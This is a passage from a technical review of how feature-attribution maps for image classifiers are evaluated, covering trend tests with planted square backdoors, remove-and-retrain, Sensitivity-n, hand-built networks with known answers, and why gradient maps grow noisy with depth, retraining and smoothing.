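He and colleagues instead test whether the map tracks changes that it should, which avoids blanking pixels. Two of their three trend tests use a backdoor, planted by adding a small white square to 5% of the training images and training the network to assign any image with the square to one chosen class. The first test follows the network during training. As it responds more strongly to the square, the top-scored pixels should cover more of it. The second test shows a trained network increasing portions of the square, from 10% to 100% in steps of 10%. The third test, which needs no backdoor, checks whether maps change a lot between training checkpoints when the loss does, and settle when it settles. Each test returns a correlation between the two trends.

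The best methods on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 had lower correlations on CIFAR-10. Averaged over the three tests, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for Integrated Gradients, from 0.86 to 0.71 for SG-SQ-IG and from 0.75 to 0.71 for occlusion. On Tiny ImageNet, most methods did well. LIME and KernelSHAP did worst, although they did best on the synthesis test with the same images.

This is an improvement in one respect, because the network has seen white squares in training and a random map can't follow the trend. But correlation ignores the size of the change, so a method can score equally well whether its coverage of the square rises from 1% to 5% or from nothing to full coverage, as long as it rises in step with the network's confidence. The square also covers only 0.13% of the picture (8 × 8 pixels in a 224 × 224 image), much less than a typical superpixel, which puts LIME at a disadvantage.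 Each correlation rests on roughly five to eleven points, and the researchers replaced the occasional checkpoint that strayed far from the expected trend.

He and colleagues also compared four networks on CIFAR-10, from MobileNetV2 with 2.3 million parameters to ResNet50 with 23.5 million. Integrated Gradients, SG-SQ-IG and occlusion did well on all four, and they concluded that the complexity of the data matters more than the complexity of the model. That seems right for the range they covered. But all four were modern deep networks with about 95% accuracy, so they didn't test the change from the two-layer networks common on MNIST to deep ones.

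### Why did other researchers beat random on ImageNet?

Gevaert and colleagues also removed single pixels from photographs, but several of the methods they tested beat a random map on ImageNet. The two studies differ in several ways.

The share of pixels removed is an unlikely explanation. Gevaert and colleagues stopped at 15% to keep the images close to real ones, and He and colleagues removed 10% or less.

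The output each study measured is a better candidate. Gevaert and colleagues tracked the logit of the class, while He and colleagues tracked its probability, which also depends on the logits of all the other classes. Suppose an image has a logit of 10 for "goldfish" and 4 for the only rival class, so the probability of "goldfish" is 0.998. Removing the fish's fins lowers the goldfish logit to 7 and leaves the rival at 4, which reduces the probability to 0.95. Random speckle lowers the goldfish logit only to 9, but it happens to look like gravel and raises the rival to 10, which reduces the probability to 0.27.

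| Change to the image | Fall in logit | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the fins | 3 | 0.04 |
| Add random speckle | 1 | 0.73 |

The map that highlighted the fins scores much better than a random map when the test uses logits, but worse than a random one when it uses probabilities. If odd-looking images raise the logits of unrelated classes, random maps outscoring attribution maps should be a much worse problem with probabilities than with logits.

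The value used to mask pixels may matter too. Gevaert and colleagues used the dataset's average colour, which stands out less than black in most photographs. On ImageNet they also tried blurred and random replacements, and the deletion scores from the different replacements correlated at 0.75 to 0.87. This suggests that the choice is secondary, but they left the random attribution map, the one at issue here, out of those correlations.

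The choice of output is probably the main reason, though nobody has varied these choices one at a time on the same network. That experiment would take little compute because it needs no training. A fairer control than random pixels would also help. Samek and colleagues removed blocks for both the real methods and the random ordering, so mask shape couldn't explain the difference between them. For tests that remove single pixels, a map computed on a different photograph could serve as the control, because it would have realistic texture in the wrong place.

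### Retraining the network

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used a test that takes more computation, called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images. If the map had found the important pixels, the new network should have trouble learning. They tested 18 methods and variants on ImageNet, bird photographs and food photographs, with five training runs for each method and percentage, or 450 per dataset.

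The random baseline shows how large the out-of-distribution problem is. With 90% of pixels removed at random, the original ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, even though the original network couldn't use it.

With retraining, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random pixels on all three datasets at every level of removal. SmoothGrad didn't beat random either. Two relatives of it did, by a wide margin. With g for the gradient on a noisy copy of the image, SmoothGrad-Squared averages g² and VarGrad takes the variance of g. They are nearly the same thing, because

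E[g²] = Var(g) + (E[g])²

and the last term is small for many images. Squaring the basic methods without adding noise lifted them only slightly above random.

These results would be devastating for the basic methods if ROAR measured faithfulness. The trouble is that the retrained network is a different network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the test with artificial data, where each example has 16 features and only the first 4 carry the label:

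x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0

Here z determines the label, and the vector a is zero outside its first four entries. The noise η enters every feature through the vector d, while ε is separate noise for each feature. A ranking that removes the 12 uninformative features first should be the worst possible. Accuracy still fell quickly under this ranking without retraining, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features were gone and removal reached the informative ones, which Hooker and colleagues count as the correct result.

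But the original model does use those 12 features. It is a least-squares fit, and its weights are proportional to

a − cd, where c = (a·d) / (|d|² + 0.01)

A feature with no information about the label still gets the weight −cdᵢ, because the model uses it to cancel the shared noise η. The model therefore fails when such features are removed, but a retrained model learns to cancel the noise with the four features that remain. So ROAR correctly identifies the features needed to predict the label but misses others that the original model depended on. The test without retraining detects those features, even though it was supposed to be the misleading test.

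Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison for much the same reason, and *GANMEX* (2020) also treats it as a measure of what matters in the dataset more than in one model. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out another problem, that the positions of the missing pixels can themselves be a cue. If a map outlines a bird accurately, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole from which a new network can learn the class.

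ROAR also depends on mask shape, but in the opposite direction from plain deletion. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two masks on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. Neither mask uses information about the network. With half of the image removed, accuracy after retraining was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. At 90% removal, the figures were 62% and 5%. A retrained network can use neighbouring pixels to make up for scattered missing ones, but a rectangle can remove the whole bird.

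Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps before running ROAR on CIFAR-10, SVHN and the bird photographs. A light Gaussian blur improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a variant meant to reduce such leaks. They proved that blurring can't add information about the network to a map, so a better ROAR score doesn't mean a more informative map. This doesn't show that the blurred map is worse, because removing noise from a measurement adds no information either and can still bring it closer to the truth. The rectangles are stronger evidence, and they also make the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared harder to interpret, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

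The amount of retraining ROAR requires limits its use in practice. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels with three runs each, and the number of trainings ruled out ImageNet. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also used CIFAR-10 instead. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 didn't drop until 70% of the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP or Guided Backpropagation were removed. Smoothing the map from the paper's own method brought its score close to Grad-CAM's, which fits Song and colleagues' account.

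DiffROAR, which Shah, Jain and Netrapalli introduced in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), trains two networks instead of one. The first sees only the highest-scored pixels of each image and the second only the lowest-scored:

DiffROAR = accuracy with the top pixels − accuracy with the bottom pixels

A positive value means the ranking separates useful pixels from less useful ones. On four image datasets, the gradients of ordinary networks often failed this test, while those of networks trained to resist adversarial changes passed. Comparing the top-ranked pixels with the bottom-ranked ones removes the need for a random baseline, but both accuracies still come from newly trained networks.

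Researchers can also train the original network on incomplete inputs from the start. Inputs with parts removed then resemble its training data, so no second network is needed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this for text, with a model that learns to fill in masked words. An image classifier could similarly train on partly blanked photographs. This doesn't help someone who needs to explain an existing network.

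### Removing segments instead of pixels

Gevaert and colleagues kept the original network and modified Sensitivity-n. Their version, Seg-Sensitivity-n, divides the image into segments, gives each segment the average score of its pixels, and removes random sets of segments instead of random sets of pixels.

Both measures were computed 100 times on the same images to compare their signal-to-noise ratios, μ²/σ², where μ is the mean of the repeated results on an image and σ is their standard deviation. The ratio was higher for the segment-based measure, Seg-Sensitivity-n, on every dataset, and much higher on ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365. Seg-Sensitivity-n also ranked the attribution methods more consistently across large photographs.

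Their explanation is that the number of possible pixel sets grows exponentially with image size, so the usual sample of 100 sets becomes a worse and worse approximation. This can't be right as stated. For roughly bell-shaped data, a correlation ρ estimated from m random sets has a standard error of about

σ ≈ (1 − ρ²) / √(m − 1)

The error bound doesn't depend on how many sets exist, just as a poll of 1,000 voters is about as precise for a large country as for a small one. With m = 100 sampled sets, the error is at most about 0.1 for both a digit and a photograph.

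What can change is the correlation itself. Putting the standard error into the signal-to-noise ratio gives

μ²/σ² ≈ (m − 1) · ρ² / (1 − ρ²)²

| True correlation ρ | Standard error with 100 sets | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 44 |

Going from 0.05 to 0.5 multiplies the ratio by more than 170, and almost all of that comes from the signal. Segments most likely help because they raise the correlation. Write the change in output as Δ = S + e, where S is the change that the scores predict and e is everything else, such as interactions between pixels and the effect of speckle. If S and e are unrelated,

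ρ = 1 / √( 1 + Var(e)/Var(S) )

Random sets of scattered pixels each include a little of the object and a little of the background, so S varies little between sets and is hard to detect over e. Removing whole segments makes S vary more because neighbouring pixels often have similar scores. If all g pixels in each segment had equal scores, Var(S) would be about g times as large as when the same number of scattered pixels is removed. For a 224 × 224 image cut into 100 segments, g is about 500. The actual gain should be smaller because real scores vary within segments and e will change too.

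A low Sensitivity-n on ImageNet could come from sampling error or from a low true correlation. If sampling were the problem, the result would be mostly noise, and using 10,000 sets would fix it by cutting the error to 0.01. If the true correlation is low, more sampling will only confirm that the attribution scores don't predict the effect of removing scattered pixels. Seg-Sensitivity-n then gives a clearer result, but it tests regions instead, so a fine-grained map can do well on one test and badly on the other. Reporting μ and σ separately would show which cause is responsible.

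### Networks with a known answer

Some researchers avoid the problem by building cases where they know in advance what the network uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set a network's weights by hand. Their images contain coloured patches on a uniform dark background, and the task is to name the colour that covers the most pixels. For a target colour (R, G, B), the network computes at each pixel

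C(r, g, b) = ReLU( I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2 )

where each I is 1 if that channel has exactly the right value and 0 if it has any other whole-number value. Three matches give 1 and anything less gives 0. Later layers add up the pixels of each colour. Every pixel in a patch therefore counts, and counts equally: for the class if it has that class's colour and, after the softmax, against it otherwise. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters.

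Designing the data alone doesn't ensure that a network uses the intended features. In one experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained an ordinary network on images whose label depended on objects at the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the centre.

Because they knew the true attribution map, they could check the tests' accuracy. They ranked attribution methods by agreement with this map and compared that ranking with the rankings from three standard tests. They then added channels that respond erratically to any colour outside the design, to imitate how a trained network reacts to unfamiliar images. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the true ranking.

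| Test | Normal network | Network that reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

This is the clearest evidence that out-of-distribution images can make a test unreliable, since nothing else changed between the columns. Insertion was affected most, as expected, since the detector flagged nearly all of He and colleagues' synthesis images as abnormal. But insertion and deletion were mediocre even on the normal network, so unfamiliar inputs can't be their only flaw.

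The methods themselves also had faults. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Integrated Gradients passed a set threshold of agreement when its baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), but failed when it was black, (0, 0, 0), although most people would barely notice the difference between the two colours. LIME passed or failed depending on which program drew its superpixels.

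A failure here proves that a method is unfaithful on at least one network of this general type, but it doesn't show how often the method fails on trained networks. The colour detectors go from full response to none when a channel changes by one step out of 255, which makes the test unusually hard for methods that use gradients.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, come closer to ordinary practice. They collected 224 × 224 photographs of similar bird species and relabelled each one positive or negative by coin flip, so that nothing about the birds predicted the label. They then altered only the positive images, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A ResNet-34 trained on these images can reliably beat 50% accuracy only by using the alteration. Of 100 such networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy.

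For these networks, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside the region F where the alteration can appear:

Attr% = Σ |φᵢ| over i in F / Σ |φᵢ| over all i

The region also counts for unaltered images, because the absence of a watermark is evidence too. None of the five methods came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. The average pixel inside the region therefore scored about 3.3 times as high as the average pixel outside, and the remaining 31% came from small scores spread over the rest of the image. But SHAP's success depended heavily on the type of alteration, and most methods didn't give the region a steadily larger share as the networks learned to use it.

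Zhou and colleagues never blank out a pixel to grade a map, so random dominance can't explain these results. Some of the failures on large photographs belong to the methods. (The networks chose between only two classes, which leaves open what a thousand classes would add.)

An ordinary ImageNet network has no such answer key, because nobody can set its weights by hand and scrambling its labels would produce a different network. The nearest substitute is the planted patch in Gevaert and colleagues' Impact Coverage, but it only tests maps of attacked images. In natural photographs, the object, its texture and its surroundings usually all indicate the same class, and a network can use any mixture of them. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on an earlier benchmark in which dogs and birds always appeared with matching backgrounds. The benchmark's correct attribution was the background, but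 the network was highly accurate on the background alone, on the animals alone and on both together.

He and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they pasted planes onto coasts and cats into bedrooms. Their network scored 90.10% on backgrounds alone and 58.45% on objects alone, so they treated the background as the region a faithful map should highlight. By that standard SG-SQ-IG did well, with a similarity of 0.81 to the background mask. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.25, partly because it highlighted the plane as well as the sky. Yet when they swapped the backgrounds, the network's prediction matched the background in only 64.55% of images. The network was evidently using the objects too, so the Integrated Gradients map may have been the more faithful one.

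## Why do attribution maps get noisier in deeper networks?

The gradient map of a large network usually looks like static, with high and low scores scattered over neighbouring pixels. Some of this scatter may be accurate, since a network could respond strongly to individual pixels. But a map can also vary for reasons unrelated to the evidence in the image. This explanation noise can come from tiny changes to the input or from the randomness of training. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for it, only some of which get worse with depth.

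### Gradients that stop resembling each other

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each small region of inputs where the same units stay active, and jumps at the region's border. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) measured how fast the gradient changes from one input to the next. They used untrained networks that take a single number as input, with 200 ReLU units per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradient at one input did not help predict the gradient at the next.

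The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from input to output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is active, and otherwise contributes nothing. When the weights are random, different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have similar gradients only as far as they share active paths. Suppose that half the units in each layer are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both of two inputs, as if coin flips decided. Half of the units that are active for one input are then active for the other as well, and over L layers the correlation between the two gradients is

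(1/2)ᴸ

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which gives the gradient a route around the ReLUs. Each layer then multiplies the gradient's variance by 1 + 1 = 2 and the covariance between two inputs by 1 + ½ = 3/2, so the correlation falls more slowly, as (3/4)ᴸ. Residual networks such as ResNet also use batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs of each unit to a standard size. The signal carried by the skip connections grows from layer to layer, and after rescaling, each new layer adds relatively less to it. The correlation then comes to roughly

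1 / √(1 + β²L)

where β is a factor that multiplies each layer's contribution before the network adds it. (Balduzzi and colleagues state the form for large L, 1/(β√L).)

| Layers L | Plain network | Skip connections | With batch normalisation, β = 1 | With batch normalisation, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
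| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

These correlations are for pairs of quite different inputs. Near neighbours share far more than half of their active units, but the correlation between their gradients also falls with depth. If a fraction c of the active units stays active in every layer, the correlation after L layers is cᴸ. With c = 0.98, the correlation is 0.96 after 2 layers, 0.62 after 24 and 0.13 after 100. So a change to the image that barely affects the gradient of a shallow network can replace most of the gradient of a deep plain network.

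The main limitation is that the analysis covers networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns but leave open how much. Their experiments with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 agree with the theory. The structure visible in the gradients at 2 layers had disappeared at 50 in plain networks but remained in residual networks. However, a trained ResNet doesn't have the fairly clean gradient maps it should have if shattering were the only problem.

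### Activations that don't matter

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that the noise comes from features that the network detects but hardly uses. For example, a filter that responds to grass will respond to the grass behind a dog. If the response is positive, it passes through the ReLU, and the backward pass then sends some gradient to those background pixels.

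To check whether background activations matter, Kim and colleagues outlined the object in 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and switched off activations inside a trained network in random order. They tracked the lead of the class's logit over the next-highest logit. Switching off activations on the object reduced this lead much more than switching off activations on the background. Yet the filters seemed to respond to both about equally often. Kim and colleagues judged this by looking at feature maps and did not count the responses, leaving that for later work.

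Kim and colleagues also replaced the upper-left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels. The patch carries no information about the class, and a network trained on these images was about as accurate as before. Its gradient maps still had non-zero scores on the patch, which they take as evidence that gradient maps can be untruthful.

This conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a non-zero gradient on the patch means that the network does respond to changes there, even if the response serves no purpose. The experiment shows that a gradient map is a poor guide to what matters in the data, but not that it misdescribes the network. Remove-and-retrain also confused these two questions. A more direct check would be to change the patch and see whether the output moves by as much as the scores predict.

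Depth matters because the backward pass multiplies the gradient by each layer's weights in turn. In Inception V4, a deep ImageNet network, Kim and colleagues saw small background gradients in the late layers become large by the time they reached the pixels, which they describe as exponential growth. But the multiplication also enlarges the gradient on the object, so the map gets worse only if the background gradient grows faster. Their evidence that it does is a set of example images.

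Their remedy, **RectGrad**, stops the background gradient at every layer. Let aᵢ be a unit's activation and Rᵢ the gradient that reaches it from above. The unit passes Rᵢ on only if

aᵢ · Rᵢ > τ

where the threshold τ is a percentile of these products in the layer. In most comparisons Kim and colleagues used the 98th percentile, so only the top 2% of units pass anything on. They illustrate the rule with the function a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ and activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so the gradient should go through a₂. Choosing by activation alone would pick a₁, and choosing by gradient alone would pick a₄, which isn't even active.

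| Method (CIFAR-10) | Remove top pixels and retrain (lower is better) | Remove bottom pixels and retrain (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Gradient | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.554 | 0.444 |
| Gradient times input | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.552 | 0.393 |
| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.338 |

RectGrad has a clear advantage in the test that removes the bottom-ranked pixels, but only a tiny one in the test that removes the top-ranked pixels. Both tests retrain the network, so they share ROAR's weaknesses. On ImageNet, the case for RectGrad is based on how its maps look.

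### Patterns from pooling and strides

Some of the static has a regular pattern, and a very simple calculation reproduces it. Many networks shrink their feature maps with strided convolutions, which move the filter two pixels at a time. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, apply one such filter, with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 in a 2 × 2 square, to a blank 16 × 16 image and take the gradient of the summed output. Each pixel meets exactly one of the four weights, so the gradient repeats this block across the image:

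| | Even column | Odd column |
|---|---|---|
| **Even row** | 1 | 1 |
| **Odd row** | 1 | −1 |

If the filter moved one pixel at a time, every pixel away from the edge would be multiplied by each of the four weights, and its gradient would be 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. The pattern therefore comes from the step size, not the picture.

Max-pooling, another way to shrink feature maps, keeps only the largest activation in each small window. During backpropagation, the whole gradient goes to that position and the others in the window get zero. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a ResNet50's gradient consists of high spatial frequencies, which are rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. The share jumped at each max-pooling step. It also jumped in an untrained ResNet50, so training isn't the cause. The share behaved quite differently when they replaced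 max-pooling with average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the window.

This mechanism depends more on image size than on the number of layers. ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 both halve the resolution five times to get from 224 × 224 pixels to the usual final grid of 7 × 7, while a small MNIST network halves it once or twice. The mechanism would therefore make ImageNet maps noisier than MNIST maps even if the networks had the same number of layers.

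Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the high frequencies are just noise by filtering them out and using the remaining gradient to predict how the output changes when the image changes slightly. The predictions were almost as good as with the full gradient, and much better than with a shuffled gradient or none. This test can detect only the frequencies that the changes to the image contain. They then chose the best cut-off frequency for each method on one set of ImageNet images and tested it on another. Insertion minus deletion rose from 0.18 to 0.28 for the gradient, from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad, and from 0.24 to 0.31 for Integrated Gradients.

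These gains are less conclusive than they look, because the researchers chose the cut-off to maximise this same measure, and filtering also turns the mask from scattered pixels into patches. On a correlation test much like Sensitivity-n, filtering changed almost nothing (0.40 to 0.39 for the gradient). Muzellec and colleagues discount that test because random maps score higher on it when they contain more high frequencies. The objection is fair, but the deletion and insertion tests are also biased, so the two results don't settle whether the filtered maps are more faithful.

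Herdt and colleagues tried to remove the checkerboard pattern at its source by replacing the strided convolutions in ImageNet networks, apart from the first, with smoother ones trained to give the same outputs. ResNet50's accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%, and its maps became visibly smoother. With DeepLIFT in hidden layers, averaged over three networks, the insertion score improved by 2.1%, but the deletion score got 11.8% worse. The researchers' explanation is that a network with strides may really rely on some pixels more than on their neighbours because of where the filter lands. If so, the checkerboard partly reflects what the original network relies on, and a method that hides it makes the map less faithful to that network.

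### Does depth itself make the map rougher?

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) reports that varying the depth of plain convolutional networks hardly changed the mix of spatial frequencies in the gradient on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It also reports that batch normalisation made the gradient much rougher, whereas in Balduzzi and colleagues' analysis batch normalisation keeps the gradients of residual networks from shattering. The paper leaves this contradiction for future research.

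The two findings may not contradict each other, because the two groups measured different things. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the gradient at one unit across different inputs, while Mehrpanah and colleagues compared neighbouring pixels within the map of a single image. A smooth map could still change completely when the image moves slightly, and a speckled one could stay steady. The groups also used different networks. Balduzzi and colleagues studied untrained networks, some with 50 or more layers, while Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks that had three to five layers in the main experiments. The claim that depth makes maps rougher is therefore poorly supported, although a theory for untrained networks does support the claim that depth makes gradients less stable.

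### Training the same network thirty times

Training starts from random weights and shows the network its images in random order. Two runs with the same data and design therefore end in different networks, often with nearly the same accuracy. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture and compared their maps of the same images. For one image, let μ be the average map and σ the map of standard deviations, pixel by pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio is

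SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squares over all pixels. The table gives the average over validation images. Imagenette pictures had 128 × 128 pixels.

| Method | CIFAR-10: VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | Imagenette: VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.436 | 0.555 | 0.435 | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.612 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
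| Integrated Gradients + SmoothGrad | 0.627 | 0.789 | 0.878 | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.453 | 0.628 | 0.554 | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| SHAP | 0.252 | 0.365 | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| LIME | 0.609 | 0.772 | 0.826 | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.612 | 1.112 | 0.680 | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.816 | 1.593 | 1.373 | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

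Every ratio except Grad-CAM's is below 1, so the variation between networks exceeds what their maps have in common. The ratios also slightly overstate what the maps share, because an average of 30 maps still contains some noise. Thirty maps with nothing in common would have a ratio of about 1/√30 = 0.18 instead of 0, and SHAP's ratios aren't far above that.

A ratio s also implies how similar two networks' maps of one image are. Their cosine similarity is about

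s² / (1 + s²)

On Imagenette, this gives 0.26 for the gradient maps of two ResNet18s and 0.16 for those of two ResNet101s. Retraining a ResNet101 will therefore probably produce a map that barely resembles the previous one for the same photograph.

Going from ResNet18 to ResNet101 lowered the ratio for the gradient, DeepLIFT and SHAP on both datasets. Integrated Gradients and LIME fell on Imagenette but held steady or rose on CIFAR-10, and top-layer Grad-CAM rose on Imagenette and fell on CIFAR-10. Larger images alone did no harm: the ResNet18 gradient scored slightly higher on Imagenette than on CIFAR-10, although the pictures had 16 times as many pixels. (For some of the slower methods, Woerl and colleagues used only 50 images, so small differences there mean little.)

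Grad-CAM's high ratios are one argument for explaining a late layer, but they may be partly due to how the method handles negative scores. It normally drops them, so its maps have a positive average whatever the image shows. Even random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, a ratio of 1.7. The gradient lacks this advantage because its positive and negative scores can cancel. A random baseline for each method would show how much of Grad-CAM's lead is real. A good deal of it probably is, since Woerl and colleagues also found its maps the least variable by eye, although different runs could still suggest different interpretations.

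To isolate the effect of depth, they used FashionMNIST, where the networks are small enough to train hundreds of them. They varied the number of convolutional layers from one to four and the number of filters from 4 to 128, with and without ReLUs and max-pooling, and trained 20 networks for each combination. The ratio fell as they added layers and rose roughly with the square root of the number of filters, as if the network were averaging over its own parallel paths. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling caused the sharpest drop. A one-layer linear network has a single best solution, so every run ends near the same weights and the maps agree. Networks with nonlinearities have many good solutions, and different runs find different ones.

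This is better evidence on depth than the comparison of ResNets, because the images and classes stay the same. It also complicates the idea that scale makes attributions worse, since large networks are wide as well as deep.

Random starting weights are only part of the cause. When all ResNet18s started from the same weights and only the other random choices in training differed, the ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830. If the average map kept its size, about 70% of the noise variance remained. Replacing batch normalisation with another kind of normalisation barely changed the ratio (0.702). A slower training method gave 0.79, so the fast training schedule isn't the cause either.

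### How many networks would it take?

Averaging cures this kind of noise. The common part of the maps stays the same while the independent part shrinks with the square root of the number of networks, so n networks raise the ratio to

SNR · √n

For the ResNet101 gradient on Imagenette, reaching a ratio of 2 requires averaging maps from 21 networks, since (2 / 0.444)² = 20.3. Correcting for the noise left in the average of 30 maps lowers the estimated ratio to about 0.41 and raises the number of networks to about 25. For SHAP on ResNet101, the number is at least 38. Training this many networks is practical for ten classes at 128 × 128 pixels, but training two dozen on all of ImageNet to explain one photograph would take a lot of computation.

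The average gradient of 21 networks is exactly the gradient of their average logit, so it explains the ensemble rather than the single network that an engineer has deployed. This suits Woerl and colleagues, who want to learn about the data, for instance which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will grow. But averaging can hide the quirks of a single network, which may be the reason it misread a particular scan.

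### When is a changing map wrong?

Suppose a picture of a car has two features, the wheels and the windscreen, and either is enough to recognise it. Half of the trained networks rely only on the wheels and the other half only on the windscreen. A perfect method gives maps of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average map is (0.5, 0.5), the standard deviations are (0.5, 0.5), and the signal-to-noise ratio is 1, even though no map contains any error. Woerl and colleagues likewise note that the variation between networks in their own results doesn't show that the attributions are wrong. They suggest that SHAP may score worst because it identifies more precisely what each network uses.

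So retraining noise counts against a method only if the networks work the same way but their maps differ. The ratio doesn't show whether the networks work the same way. Retraining noise also complicates any test that compares a trained network's map with another network's, since maps from two properly trained networks already differ.

A map that changes when the input moves slightly is a different problem, because the network stays the same. Take a function of one input:

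f(x) = sin x + 0.03 · sin 100x

In f(x) = sin x + 0.03 · sin 100x, the second term never moves the output by more than 0.03, but it dominates the gradient, which is cos x + 3 · cos 100x. The gradient is 4 at x = 0 and about −2 at x = 0.0314. Both values are correct, but they aren't much use for understanding how f behaves between 0 and 1, because the gradient only describes f very close to each point.

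*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves the general result that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies. These are frequencies in the network's response as a pixel value changes, not the spatial frequencies of a checkerboard. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the two are linked in images, where neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, so a network with sharper responses should have rougher gradient maps.

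The explanation method can also add noise. LIME uses random variations of the image, so two runs on the same image and network can give different explanations. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Mao and colleagues, 2022) shows this with VGG16. Using more samples reduces this noise but provides no more information about the network.

### What smoothing gains and loses

In the example above, SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s multiplies a ripple of frequency ω by

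e^(−ω²s²/2)

With s = 0.02, the slow term keeps nearly all of its gradient while the ripple's gradient falls from 3 to 0.41, so the slow term now dominates. If the two terms belonged to different pixels, smoothing would have reversed the pixels' ranking. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* reports the same effect for SmoothGrad-Squared, where a pixel may look important at one noise level and unimportant at another. A smoothed map is therefore of little use unless its noise level is also reported.

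The usual advice, according to the survey *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), is noise of 10 to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel. The original paper, *SmoothGrad* (2017), chose such settings by how the maps looked. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, tested the choice on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their method, SmoothTaylor, averages over noisy copies z of the image x:

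φᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − zᵢ) · ∂f(z)/∂zᵢ ]

The test replaced the 30 highest-scored blocks of 15 × 15 pixels with random values and measured the area under the curve of the remaining output. If the output did not fall, the area would be about 30. The noise is in units of normalised pixel values, and each map is an average over 100 noisy copies of the image.

| Noise | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|
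| 0.0001 | 23.45 | 23.00 |
| 0.01 | 23.90 | 23.46 |
| 0.1 | 22.03 | 21.44 |
| 0.3 | 21.24 | 20.83 |
| 0.5 | 21.25 | 21.00 |
| 1 | 21.88 | 22.16 |
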